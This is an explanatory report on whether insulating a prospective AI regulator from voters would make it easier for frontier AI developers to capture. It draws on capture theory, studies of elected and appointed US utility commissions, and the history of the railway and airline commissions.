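# Does insulation from voters make AI regulators easier for industry to capture?

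## What capture and insulation mean, and why the effect could go either way

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the agency that oversees it to serve the industry's interests. American scholars developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1970s, largely by studying federal commissions that set railway rates, licensed airlines and allotted radio frequencies. Many of those commissions were independent, meaning that commissioners served fixed terms and a president could not dismiss them merely for disagreeing about policy. Governments around the world have since set up independent regulators in fields such as telecoms, energy, finance and medicines, and many proposals for regulating AI would create an independent AI regulator.

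Suppose a legislature creates an AI safety authority. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and a minister can remove them only for misconduct. A levy on developers pays for the staff, so no budget committee can cut off its money. The authority oversees a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These firms are very rich, employ many of the people who understand the models best, and can afford to contest every clause of every rule. Neither voters nor the politicians they elect can remove the authority's members for decisions they dislike. Would the authority end up answering mainly to the firms?

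The usual reasons for insulating a regulator from voters are to give the industry a stable environment, make policy decisions last longer and encourage staff to develop deeper expertise. Carrigan and Poole (2015) list these benefits in a study of how governments structure regulators, and they include weaker public accountability among the drawbacks. That drawback is more serious if voters were helping to limit the industry's influence.

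### What counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. One bad ruling is not enough, and neither is a rule that happens to suit the industry, since firms can profit from an official's mistake or from a rule that also serves the public. Showing capture also requires stating what the public interest required, which is hard. In ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago, Carpenter has suggested using the intent of the statute as the standard instead. This does not work where the industry shaped the statute itself.

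Industries can want more regulation or less. The older studies of capture dealt with barriers to entry. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think the more common kind now is what they call corrosive capture, in which firms want less regulation and get it through weak rules or through strong rules that nobody enforces. A large AI developer might benefit from both kinds, since an expensive licensing regime would burden its smaller rivals more than itself, and a testing requirement without inspectors would not burden any developer.

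Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, consider a regulation worth having if its social benefit B minus its cost K exceeds some threshold η. Capture that does damage C is strong if it pushes the net benefit below the threshold, so that B − K − C < η, and weak if the public still gains on balance. If η is 0, B is 10 and K is 4, capture that destroys 3 units of value is weak and capture that destroys 7 is strong. Strong capture is a reason to abolish or replace the regulation, while weak capture, which Moss and Carpenter suspect is far more common, is a reason to repair it.

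Industries influence regulators through several channels. They direct money mostly to politicians, as campaign donations and lobbying, and the politicians then put pressure on the regulator. Staff also move in both directions between a regulator and the firms it oversees, which is known as the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job at a firm has a reason not to offend it. Threats of lawsuits or political retaliation can frighten officials who would refuse a bribe. Regulators may also need data, access or expertise that only the regulated firms have, and this information dependence lets the firms choose much of what the regulator knows. After years of dealing with the same people, regulators may also adopt the industry's view of the world and favour the industry in good faith, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture.

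Fixed terms and a protected budget can stop legislators from pressuring a regulator on behalf of donors, but companies can still offer its staff jobs, control the data it needs, and meet with it every week. Much of the disagreement over insulation is about how much of an industry's influence runs through politicians.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that a critic could refute, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry. The accuser should also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Accusers often offer a motive instead of evidence of the industry's action, which can be hard to document.

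Some of the most famous evidence of capture does not show that it happened. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while the supervision stayed "almost entirely nominal", and that with age it would come round to the railways' view. The letter proves only that an interested lawyer expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture itself. Only the commission's decisions can show whether it behaved as he expected.

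Another classic case of capture turned out to be poorly supported. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and the usual story was that established stations had quietly arranged this to keep rivals out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record, as Moss and Carpenter recount, and found no evidence that the stations had tried to influence the decision improperly. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the refusal.

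Statistical studies have not settled much either. Stigler held that scholars should deduce a law's true purpose from its effects, by asking who gained. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves income from somebody to somebody, so scholars will always find a winner. According to *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013), several generations of research have found that agency decisions correlate with what the industry wanted, but few of these studies could rule out that the industry and the public wanted the same thing. Democracy Journal's *Getting Regulation Right* (2015) quotes Philip Wallach, who argues that the charge of capture lets critics avoid showing why a policy fails the public, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of the industry.

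Carpenter and Moss accept that their high standard of proof will leave some real capture undiagnosed. This is a serious problem for a young AI regulator, since proof takes years of decisions and records of what the firms did to influence them. Lax regulation alone is weak evidence of capture, because a regulator may go easy on firms when it has too few staff or when the legislature wanted it to. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, adds that in a very complex industry even a regulator who cares only about the public may have to rely on the firms for information, and that the result, though it favors industry, can still be better than a ban or no regulation.

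### Two kinds of independence

Insulation means the legal or practical barriers that keep voters and elected politicians from steering a regulator. It too is a matter of degree. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes independence as a set of features, such as fixed terms, limits on removal and appeal to the courts, and says no agency has all of them.

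*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti 2010) describes an index that the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built from a similar bundle for European regulators. A regulator's score depends on four groups of legal provisions: the terms, appointment and dismissal of its leaders; its formal relationship with elected politicians; its control over money and staff; and its powers. The highest score in the sample was 0.83. The median regulator scored under 0.3 in Germany and Austria and over 0.6 in Ireland and Italy. The imagined AI authority would score higher if it were funded by fees from the firms it regulates instead of a government grant, because the index measures distance from politicians, not from those firms. Distance from the firms depends on other features, such as limits on officials' later jobs, which the legal scholar Rachel Barkow counts among the design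 choices that matter.

Provisions of this kind make up formal independence, which is independence written into law. Actual independence is the independence a regulator has in its daily decisions, and it may be from politicians, industry, both or neither. Gilardi and Maggetti judge it by signs such as how often people pass through the revolving door, how often officials meet politicians or firms, how partisan appointments are, and how much outsiders influence the regulator's budget and rules.

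A regulator's formal independence is a poor guide to its independence in practice. Across 16 European regulators of telecoms, finance and competition, one extra point of formal independence was associated with 0.37 of a point more actual independence from politicians, but the standard error was 0.43, so the true link could easily be zero. Formal independence explained 5% of the variation in actual independence. The Swedish finance regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had a good deal of independence on paper and little in practice, while the German finance regulator was more independent in practice than on paper. Sixteen cases are too few to detect a modest link, so the law may still matter. But the result supports Gilardi and Maggetti's conclusion that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence, whether from politicians or from the regulated industry.

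Gilardi and Maggetti's findings on industry are more suggestive. The regulators most independent of firms in practice were those heavily involved in European networks of regulators, where they gained information and allies from abroad. Gilardi and Maggetti also link independence from politicians to independence from industry. They argue that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one with little independence from politicians should have a lot from industry. But an agency independent of politicians may be independent of industry as well. Even an agency independent of both may regulate badly. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent in law and in practice, but critics blamed its light touch for its failure to prevent the financial crisis of 2008.

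### Why insulation might help the industry

An industry pays close attention to a rule that costs it a billion dollars, while the same billion spread over a whole country costs each person a few dollars. Engstrom (2013) treats this difference in stakes as the core of the classic account of capture. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, told a Senate committee that he would like cleaner air but is very unlikely to found a group to campaign for it, because everyone would enjoy the result whether or not they had helped. He would get more for his money from a new television. He acknowledged exceptions, including the National Rifle Association.

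Stigler built this into a theory of politics. Voters choose rarely, and they choose between candidates who each take positions on many issues. Learning the merits of any one policy takes time and will almost never change the outcome, so most people sensibly don't bother. His example was the quota on oil imports, which by his figure cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, or very roughly $25 a head. He thought an informed public would reject the quota in a direct vote. But there is no such vote, and no candidate can win office on the combined support of everyone who objects to import quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and surplus navy yards, each for a separate reason.

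Electoral accountability is the power of voters to punish a regulator, either directly at the ballot or through the politicians who appoint it. It depends on salience, meaning how much an issue affects how people vote. In *Regulatory Capture, Public Interest and the Public Agenda*, Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence (1990) argue that regulators can serve special interests as long as the public finds them hard to watch, and that they lose this freedom once an issue reaches the public agenda.

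Marver Bernstein, a political scientist at Princeton, had described a life cycle for independent regulatory commissions in a 1955 book. A public outcry produces a commission, which begins with zeal and little experience. The people who campaigned for it then turn to other things, and the commissioners, left alone with the industry, learn to get along with it and eventually protect it. In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein attacked the belief that independence is an honourable escape from politics. He argued that a regulator needs political leaders to defend it, and that presidents had tended to give appointments to the commissions a low priority. He also noted that where a technology is new and changes quickly, the line between regulating an industry and promoting it blurs. That is a problem even for an agency without a dual mandate, which is a legal duty to do both. In the same article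 he complained that hardly anyone had studied regulators empirically, a criticism that also applies to much of his own thesis.

Weingast (1978) argued that the decline can be reversed. In his model, producers dominate an agency once the issue no longer wins or loses votes for politicians, but the agency can recover if voters take the issue up again. Fixed terms and a separate budget obstruct that recovery by making it harder for politicians to respond to voters by changing the agency. Carpenter and Moss similarly say that corrosive capture often results from a regulator's growing independence from the legislature, without the approval of voters in repeated elections. These arguments assume that voters would pay attention to the agency if they could influence it, so insulation removes very little pressure from voters on an issue that never becomes salient.

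### Why insulation might hinder the industry

Stigler's theory can also support the view that insulation makes capture harder. In his account, an industry seeks favours from a political party rather than from the regulator, and offers "votes and resources" in return, including donations, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. A representative who refuses ten large industries will face ten that want someone else elected. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, criticise him for making little effort to distinguish legislators from bureaucrats, although the two face different incentives. If industry gets its favours through elected politicians, a regulator they cannot steer is less useful to it. Stigler wrote that getting a different railway commission would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners on some basis other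 than their services to the railways.

Laurence Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, gives a mathematical version of the argument. A firm wants approval for a product that may be good or bad. It can run tests, and the more it spends the more accurate they are, from a coin toss at zero effort towards certainty. A decision-maker who starts out inclined to reject will follow a favourable test only if its accuracy is at least

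q₀b₀ / (q₀b₀ + q₁b₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the chances that the product is bad or good, and b₀ and b₁ are the values that the decision-maker puts on rightly rejecting and rightly approving. Say the chances are equal. A politician who values a right rejection at 3 and a right approval at 2 needs an accuracy of 60%. An agency head who values them at 9 and 1 needs 90%. A firm that finds testing expensive will bring the politician a 60% test and stop there. The politician would like a better one but cannot credibly hold out for it, because once the 60% test is on the desk, approving is no worse than refusing. The agency head really would refuse, so the firm goes on to 90%, provided approval is worth that much to it. The politician does better by handing over the decision, even by the politician's own values.

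Tai then lets the firm try to capture the politician or the agency head. Lobbying that only shifts the politician's sympathies changes nothing as long as the agency remains the stricter of the two, because the politician still gains by leaving the decision to the agency. Rewarding the politician works better for the firm, and even a small reward can get a softer agency head appointed. The firm can also try to capture the agency head directly, and the model's only protection against this is ethics rules, which Tai expects to do more good than compulsory disclosure. The benefit of insulation therefore depends on the agency starting out stricter than the politicians and staying that way. In a related model, *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017), the politician does best with an agency that is more sceptical of the industry than the politician is but not completely immune to influence, so that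 the industry can still win it over by producing better information.

Economists have also defended independence while expecting it to make capture easier. *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2007) compares a regulator who belongs to the governing party and leaves with it against one who stays whoever wins. The firm can bribe either regulator to manipulate information. It can strike a deal with the party's regulator only after the election, but it can also strike one with the permanent regulator beforehand and spread the payments over the possible results. Spreading helps because risk rises faster than the size of the bribe. If risk grows with the square of the bribe, two payments of 5 carry half the risk of one payment of 10. Independence therefore makes capture more expensive to prevent. It also stops policy from swinging with each change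 of government, and in the model that gain is larger, so society comes out ahead. The result supports insulating an AI regulator for the sake of steady rules, but counts against it on the narrower question of capture.

### The two arguments in numbers

An example with numbers invented for this report puts both arguments on one scale. Suppose a regulator's strictness runs from 0 to 10 and settles at the weighted average of the levels that different pressures pull it towards. Industry, which deals with the regulator directly, pulls towards 2 with weight 3. Professional standards pull towards 7 with weight 2. These standards include the staff's concern for the agency's reputation, meaning what scientists, courts, the press, legislators and the industry believe about its competence and integrity. An insulated regulator is subject only to these two pressures, so its strictness is (3 × 2 + 2 ×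 7) / 5 = 4.0.

| Regulator | Further pressures | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated | None | 4.0 |
| Open to politics, attentive voters | Voters towards 7 (weight 3); industry through politicians towards 2 (weight 1) | 4.8 |
| Open to politics, strong donors | Voters towards 7 (weight 1); industry through politicians towards 2 (weight 3) | 3.7 |
| Insulated, with a public advocate | Advocate towards 7 (weight 2) | 4.9 |

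Insulation lowers strictness from 4.8 to 4.0 where voters pay attention, and raises it from 3.7 to 4.0 where donors outweigh voters. With these numbers, insulation has no effect when the voters' weight is two-thirds of the weight that industry exerts through politicians.

The gain in the second case could disappear, because firms that can no longer use politicians may put that effort into influencing the regulator directly. If they shift one of their three units of political weight to the direct channel, for instance by hiring more former officials, the insulated regulator's strictness falls to (4 × 2 + 2 × 7) / 6 = 3.7, which cancels the gain, and any larger shift makes insulation harmful.

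The public advocate in the last row is a counterweight, meaning a rule or institution that adds pressure against the industry's side or blocks one of the industry's channels. Moss and Carpenter list others, including judicial review, press coverage, public comment on draft rules and independent scientific advisers. In the example, the advocate needs a weight of only 1.75, a little over half of what the voters supplied, to bring the insulated body back to 4.8, because the industry's route through politicians stays shut. Real advocates do not gain such weight automatically. In a study that Moss and Carpenter summarise, Daniel Schwarcz attributes consumer advocates' success to a shared purpose and a combination of legitimacy and expertise. For frontier AI models, expertise may be the hardest of these to find outside the firms.

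## Elected and appointed utility commissioners in the US states

Every US state has a public utility commission that sets the prices private electricity monopolies may charge. Voters elect the commissioners in ten states, and governors appoint them in most of the others. Both groups do much the same job and regulate similar companies, so comparing them comes closest to a direct test of whether distance from voters makes regulators more favorable to their industry. Besley's (2002) survey of the research, *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, describes appointment as an insulating layer between citizens and regulators.

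Comparing elected and appointed commissioners tests only one kind of insulation. Both groups serve fixed terms, and the governors who appoint commissioners are themselves elected. The comparison therefore shows what changes when voters influence commissioners through a politician instead of directly. It is weaker evidence about a body that politicians cannot steer at all.

Commissions set prices in a proceeding called a rate case. The utility asks for more income, and the commission holds hearings, then decides which costs customers should cover and how much profit to add. The main figure in dispute is the allowed return on equity, the percentage that shareholders may earn on their investment in the company. If shareholders have $1 billion invested, an allowed return of 10% adds $100 million a year to customers' bills, and 9.6% adds $96 million. Van Orden's *Power Play*, a study of utilities'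 political donations, notes that there is no correct method for choosing the percentage, and that the utility knows better than the commission how low it could go without scaring off investors. Commissioners can strongly favor the utility or its customers without breaking any rule.

### One vote for governor, many issues

The method of selecting commissioners may matter because, as Besley and Coate (2003) argue in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, much as Stigler did, utility prices hardly ever decide a vote for governor. That one vote also covers taxes, schools and crime. Other economists have modelled the method of selection as irrelevant, on the reasoning that governors need votes too and so should appoint commissioners who keep the typical voter happy.

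Suppose a state has 100 voters. Ten of them work for the utility or own its shares, and will vote for whichever party promises it higher prices. The other 90 would each save $60 a year if prices were lower, but they care far more about taxes and schools, on which 45 side with party A and 45 with party B. If A promises lower prices and B promises higher prices, none of the 90 changes sides, and B wins by 55 to 45. A can avoid this only by matching B's promise, so the utility gets higher prices whoever wins. If the state instead elects its commissioners separately, prices are the only issue in that contest, and the candidate who promises lower prices wins by 90 to 10. The same logic applies if the utility offers the parties donations instead of votes.

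The argument assumes that people ignore utility prices when they choose a governor. In the example, if six of B's supporters cared enough about prices to switch, A could safely promise lower prices, since it would then win by 51 to 49. The argument also assumes that people who vote for a commissioner know what commissioners do. If most of them don't, the candidate with more advertising may win, and the utility can pay for the advertising.

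### Lower bills and more power cuts

According to Besley's survey, Besley and Coate tested the idea on 40 states that kept one method of selection from 1960 to 1997. They compared long-run average electricity prices, controlling for nationwide year-to-year changes, each state's production costs, and other economic and demographic differences. Households in states that elected their commissioners paid significantly less, with a difference of about $60 a year at 1992 prices. Those states also passed on less of any change in costs to customers. This second result is harder to explain by a permanent advantage, such as cheap fuel nearby, because it concerns how prices respond to changes in costs.

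Earlier researchers had mostly found no effect from electing commissioners. Kenneth Costello reviewed their work in 1984 and concluded that the choice between election and appointment probably made little difference to the average customer. Besley thinks the newer study did better because it averaged prices over decades, while most of the older ones compared states at a single point in time. Three other studies from the 1990s also found elected regulators tougher on industry. One found lower telephone charges in states that elect their regulators, and another found that electricity companies in such states had lower credit ratings, which is consistent with regulators holding down profits. The third looked at California's Proposition 103, which made the insurance commissioner an elected official, and found that the market value of life insurers doing business there fell sharply. The proposition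 also ordered cuts in other insurers' premiums, so investors may have been reacting to more than the switch to an elected commissioner.

The main weakness in this evidence is that states choose their own method. The ten that elect commissioners are mostly in the South and on the Great Plains, and they may differ from the rest in ways that controls don't capture. Besley and Coate left out the six states that switched methods, so their study never compares a state with its own past. Utilities and politicians also have views on which method a state should use. Skibell (2026) reports in *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections* that after Democrats won two seats on Georgia's commission in 2025, Republicans in Alabama introduced a bill to replace elections with appointments. A Republican leader in Alabama's senate presented the bill as protection from the "environmental extremists"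 who had "captured" Georgia's commission. The bill failed, but if others like it pass where utilities are losing elections, later price comparisons will partly reflect differences in political strength.

Later work has not settled whether elected commissions set lower rates than appointed ones. Heern (2023), in *Who's controlling our energy future?*, calls the research on selection methods extensive and inconclusive, citing some studies that found lower rates under elected commissions, some that found higher rates because utilities paid for campaigns, and some that found little difference. Van Orden, who covers much the same literature, cites only the studies that found elected commissioners more responsive to the public. The evidence probably leans towards somewhat lower bills under election, but too weakly to support a theory of capture.

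Lower bills are also an incomplete measure of the public interest. Besley and Coate found more power interruptions between 1984 and 1997 in states with elected commissioners, which they took as a hint that utilities there invested less. A gas or electricity company cannot move its pipes or power stations once it has built them, so a regulator looking for votes can hold prices down afterwards. Companies that expect this invest less. Werner Troesken, a historian of the gas industry, found that gas companies saw state commissions as more sympathetic to them than local regulators, and that state commissions made it easier for cities to attract private capital. By the Carpenter and Moss standard, a higher price in an appointing state does not prove capture, because some of it may pay for a grid that fails less often.

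### Regulators who avoid complaints

A commissioner may go easy on a company without receiving anything from it. Clare Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, starts from the fact that a utility knows its own costs better than the commission does. When those costs fall, the commission can open a review and cut prices. If it cuts too far, the company will complain and use its own figures to prove the mistake, making the commissioners look incompetent. If it cuts too little, or never opens a review, the company keeps quiet and customers lack the figures to notice. Commissioners who worry about how they look will therefore err in the company's favour, which Leaver calls minimal squawk behaviour.

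This fear should be strongest in commissioners who will soon need another job, so short terms should make the problem worse. The usual theory of capture predicts the opposite, because a long term gives a company more time to win a commissioner over. Leaver compared state commissions and found that longer terms were associated with more frequent rate reviews and lower household bills. The result supports at least one form of insulation, a long fixed term, although such a term only reduces the danger. An AI regulator that depends on developers for test results could expect expert rebuttals when it was too strict but no objections when it was too lenient.

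### Campaign money in both systems

Van Orden's study comes closest to showing that utilities' political money affects what commissions decide. A 1935 federal law barred many electricity companies from giving company funds to political campaigns until Congress repealed it in 2005. The repeal let utilities donate directly in 30 states, while the other 20 kept their own bans. After the repeal, the returns that commissions allowed in the 30 states rose by 0.4 percentage points relative to those in the other 20, worth roughly $4 million a year to each utility.

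Donations more than doubled, but the increase was only about $46,000 a year per utility. If the donations caused the whole change, each extra dollar brought in about $87. Either small donations are enough to influence state politicians, or the donations came along with other kinds of lobbying that Van Orden could not observe. The details fit influence through politicians. Donations rose most in the years when commissions set new rates. The effect on returns was strong in states with no limit on corporate donations and muted in states with a cap, and returns were also higher where the legislature took part in choosing commissioners. Other industries may differ, since Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021), whom Van Orden cites, found that looser donation rules did not win insurance companies better treatment from their regulators. The effect on customers is also modest. For a utility with half a million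 households, $4 million comes to at most $8 a household a year, well below Besley and Coate's $60.

Van Orden's finding supports insulation, because it suggests that utilities exert part of their influence through the politicians who control a commission. Electing the commissioners removes that channel but creates another, since candidates need money for their own campaigns. Heern suggests that a utility has little need to get its own people elected when it can contribute to whoever is running. In his data on 818 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2020, elected commissioners were much more likely than appointed ones to have a background only in elected office, with no professional experience in utility regulation or the industry. They may therefore be less beholden to the companies and less knowledgeable about them.

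Louisiana and Arizona elect their commissions, and utilities have spent money on the elections. In Louisiana in 2014, Forest Bradley-Wright ran for a seat and refused donations from companies the commission regulates, which was rare in the state. He lost by 1.6 percentage points to a candidate who had generous support from those companies, according to Floodlight's *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee. What could go wrong?* The companies' money may not have decided the race, because an arson attack linked to his campaign had also led to the loss of an adviser and some of his fund-raising.

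In Arizona, Pinnacle West, the parent of the state's biggest private utility, Arizona Public Service, gave about $10.7 million to political groups active in the 2014 elections. Some of those groups backed two candidates for the utility commission, who both won. The company refused to confirm the spending until 2019, when it gave documents to the commission. In 2017, the commission had approved a rate increase. The spending shows that the company tried to influence its regulator, but the increase is weaker evidence that it succeeded, since utilities often win increases without secret money. Voters could still respond once they knew about the spending. In 2021, a commission with different members cut the utility's allowed return from 10% to 8.7%, though a court later reversed parts of the decision.

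The effect did not last. In *Asleep at the Switch* (2026), the Sierra Club, a campaign group, accuses Arizona's commission of siding with the utilities. It cites an 8% price rise for Arizona Public Service in 2024 and a new policy that lets utilities propose annual increases with less public involvement. Price rises alone cannot prove capture, but the policy change matters for the argument about elections because it gives customers fewer occasions to notice what the commission is doing.

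Ohio's governor appoints its utility commissioners. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy, a large electricity company, admitted paying $4.3 million to a company belonging to Samuel Randazzo shortly before the governor made him chair of the commission in 2019. Under Randazzo, the commission dropped a requirement for FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities to file a new rate case, which the company feared would lower its income. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died in 2024 before a trial. FirstEnergy also admitted paying about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, who pushed into law the public bailout it wanted for two nuclear power stations.

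Ohio meets the strict standard of proof for capture better than almost any other case, because there was a payment, an admitted purpose and a decision that followed. It also matches Tai's model, in which a firm benefits from rewarding a politician who can choose a softer regulator. But investigators found this evidence because FirstEnergy broke criminal law. A company that only donated to a governor and recommended a friendly lawyer for the commission would have left much less evidence.

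### Power bills on the ballot in 2025 and 2026

Georgia elects its commission, but for years this did little to hold prices down. The five commissioners, all Republicans, approved six rate increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill, according to Swartz (2026), in *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*. Part of the money went to Plant Vogtle, a nuclear power station that cost $35 billion, nearly twice its budget. Voters had little influence over the increases partly because officials had postponed the commission's elections for several years over a lawsuit alleging discrimination against voters.

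The vote finally took place in November 2025, with no other statewide contest on the ballot. Two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, beat two sitting Republicans and carried 22 counties that Donald Trump had won a year earlier. Campaigners had to work hard to get voters' attention. One voter, a retired nurse who had voted for Trump three times, had never heard of the commission until they came to her apartment building. Skibell reports that the political committee of Georgia Conservation Voters, an environmental group, spent $2.3 million on the campaign, and that its national affiliates added $1 million. The two new commissioners were still in the minority, and in February 2026 the board voted three to two against reconsidering a vast expansion of the grid for data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, among other things.

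Fortune (2025) reported that Republicans called the 2025 result a fluke of an off-year ballot. A year later Hubbard kept his seat and another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, won an open one, which gave the party a majority. Edwards beat a Republican who had more than $3 million in support from pro-industry groups, while climate groups raised more than $2 million for the Democrats. Industry money clearly did not decide this race, but the result is poor evidence that power bills did. Democrats won every statewide office in Georgia that night, and many of their voters would presumably have chosen a Democratic commissioner regardless of their power bills.

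There were similar contests in other states. In Arizona, two Democrats won seats on a commission that Republicans still control, after bills at Arizona Public Service had risen by 52% in five years (Heatmap News, *Democrats Just Regained a Say in Arizona's Power Bills*, 2026). The anger was on both sides. In Alabama, a Republican who campaigned against data centres had already unseated a sitting commissioner in June (Hedgepeth, *Alabama's Self-Proclaimed 'AI Watchman' Unseats Incumbent Public Service Commissioner*, 2026).

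These elections bear on both assumptions in Besley and Coate's argument. In Georgia, a separate ballot made prices the main issue only after a large increase and an expensive campaign, which suggests that an elected commission can face very little pressure from voters for a long time. Prices also became an issue in the 2026 elections for governor. Pomerantz reports in *These governors won the ratepayer revolt election* (2026) that many candidates promised to rein in utilities. He runs a utility watchdog, and admits that he is biased and that larger issues decided the elections. But if voters for governor start to care about power bills, the difference between electing and appointing commissioners should shrink, because a governor will then lose votes by appointing commissioners who favor the utility.

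Electricity suits this kind of accountability unusually well because customers get a bill every month. The average Georgia household could see that it was paying $516 more a year. People get no regular report of the risk from an AI model, so voters would have to learn about a lax AI regulator from journalists, whistleblowers or an accident.

Elections also leave industry with some ways to influence regulators. In August 2026 Georgia Power, the state's main utility, announced a deal to supply an OpenAI data centre near Savannah that would need about 3,200 megawatts. The company said the deal would be worth $15 a month to a typical customer. According to Sanders (2026), in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*, the public got only a summary and a heavily redacted contract, without the energy prices or construction costs needed to check the claim. Sanders also reports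 that Tricia Pridemore, a Republican who gave up her seat on the commission to run for Congress and lost, now works for a company that builds data centres. Her move isn't evidence that she did anything for the industry while in office, but it shows that elected commissioners also go on to industry jobs.

### Paying someone to argue for customers

Most states have tried to counter utilities' influence with a consumer advocate, a public office whose lawyers and economists represent households in rate cases, whether commissioners are elected or appointed. The advocate can demand the utility's figures, call expert witnesses and challenge the company's request. Leaver's model suggests this might help because a commission that is too generous to the utility normally hears no complaint, and an advocate with access to the figures can make one.

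*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) found that commissions allowed utilities lower returns where a consumer advocate took part. An earlier study by two of the same researchers found the same. Van Orden takes this as a sign that commissions listen to consumers more when one organised body speaks for them. The link may not be entirely causal, since a state that pays for an advocate may have a more consumer-minded commission anyway. Still, an advocate works through the hearing itself, so one could also be added to a regulator insulated from voters.

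Consumers also organise without the state's help, and William Gormley observed in 1981 that consumer movements were much more likely to be active in states that appointed their commissioners. People who cannot vote a commissioner out may put more effort into hearings. If so, comparisons of bills understate the effect of elections alone, because activism in the appointing states offsets part of it. The pattern also gives some reason to hope that an insulated AI regulator would attract watchdog groups, though they would have to master a far more technical subject without seeing most of the evidence.

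A public advocate depends on politicians for its funding. Georgia closed its advocate's office in 2008, after the state cut the office's funding, so households had no public advocate during the six rate increases. Ohio kept its advocate throughout the FirstEnergy affair. The advocate could argue against the company before the commission, but the legislature passed the bailout and the governor chose the commission's chair.

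## The US independent commissions, from railways to the 2026 Supreme Court ruling

Congress gave many federal regulators more distance from politicians than most states give their utility commissioners. Members of the federal independent commissions typically serve five to seven years, neither party may hold more than a bare majority of seats, and until June 2026 the law protected most members from dismissal. If insulation keeps an industry's influence out, it should have done so at these commissions.

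### The railway commission and the airline board

The first US independent commission was the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress set up in 1887 to stop railways from overcharging farmers and merchants who had no other way to ship their goods. Those shippers were its main defenders for its first decades, but by the 1940s the railways had taken over that role. The commission decided who could enter the trucking business and set minimum charges for trucks and barges, which limited how far they could undercut the railways.

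Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (marasmus means wasting away), blamed capture by the railways for the attacks that the commission was facing in Congress. He argued that it had come to depend on one industry for political support and had lost its standing with everybody else, which is close to the life cycle that Bernstein described three years later. He proposed ending the commission's independence by moving its regulatory work to the Department of Commerce, under the policy guidance of the secretary, who answers to the president. He defended the idea in *The ICC Re-Examined* (1952), an exchange with C. P. Dickerman and Charles Morgan. A weakness of the proposal was that the department's main job was to help business.

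The railways' support does not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. A 1920 law had required the commission to set charges that would let the railways earn a fair return, so some of the protection was Congress's policy. Congress also put trucks under the commission in 1935 and barges in 1940, after the railways had lobbied for regulation of their competitors. The commissioners' job security could not stop the railways from lobbying Congress.

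The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), the airline regulator that Stigler accused of keeping newcomers out, had much the same structure, but it eventually dismantled its own rules. Its members set fares and decided which airline could fly which route. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings showing that flights within California and Texas, which the board did not regulate, cost far less than regulated flights of similar length. In 1977 President Carter chose Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist who had run New York's utility commission, to chair the board. Under Kahn, the board approved discount fares and let airlines onto each other's routes, although most large carriers objected. In 1978 Congress passed a law phasing out the board's control of routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

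Part of the difference lay in who picked the chair. *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2013) notes that presidents often use the chairs they appoint to advance an agenda. The president named the CAB's chair every year, while the ICC's members rotated the post among themselves until 1969. But earlier presidents had also named the CAB's chair during the almost forty years when it protected the airlines, so this cannot be the whole explanation. By the late 1970s voters were angry about inflation and had learned from the hearings of a cheaper fare to compare with their own, and economists had produced a large body of research against the board's rules. Kahn also had a university career to return to and did not need a job from an airline.

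The ICC then changed too, letting more truckers into the business in the late 1970s, when Carter chose its chair. Congress cut back the ICC's control of trucks and railways in 1980 and abolished it in 1995. Commissioners with secure terms had protected an industry while hardly anyone else was watching, then opened it to competition once a president and Congress wanted that. Levine and Forrence described this pattern.

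Corrosive capture would be harder to undo. Kahn's board could bring fares down largely by letting airlines that wanted to cut prices or fly new routes do so. An AI regulator that had been too lax would have to write new rules and enforce them against the large developers, and probably none of them would be asking for the change.

### Who still gets a hearing

Two commissions are too few to show whether insulation usually helps or hinders an industry. In a study published in 2008, political scientists surveyed interest groups across the US states about their access to state environmental agencies and compared the answers with each agency's legal design. Groups that supplied less valuable information reported less access to agencies that legislatures had insulated from politicians, but groups with better information did not.

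The survey measured the access that groups reported, not what the agencies decided, and a company that gets all the meetings it wants can still fail to influence a decision. The finding also does not mean that industry always keeps its access, and an environmental group with good pollution data would keep its access too. It is still discouraging for AI regulation, because frontier developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. They would probably lose little access to an insulated regulator, while smaller campaign groups could lose theirs.

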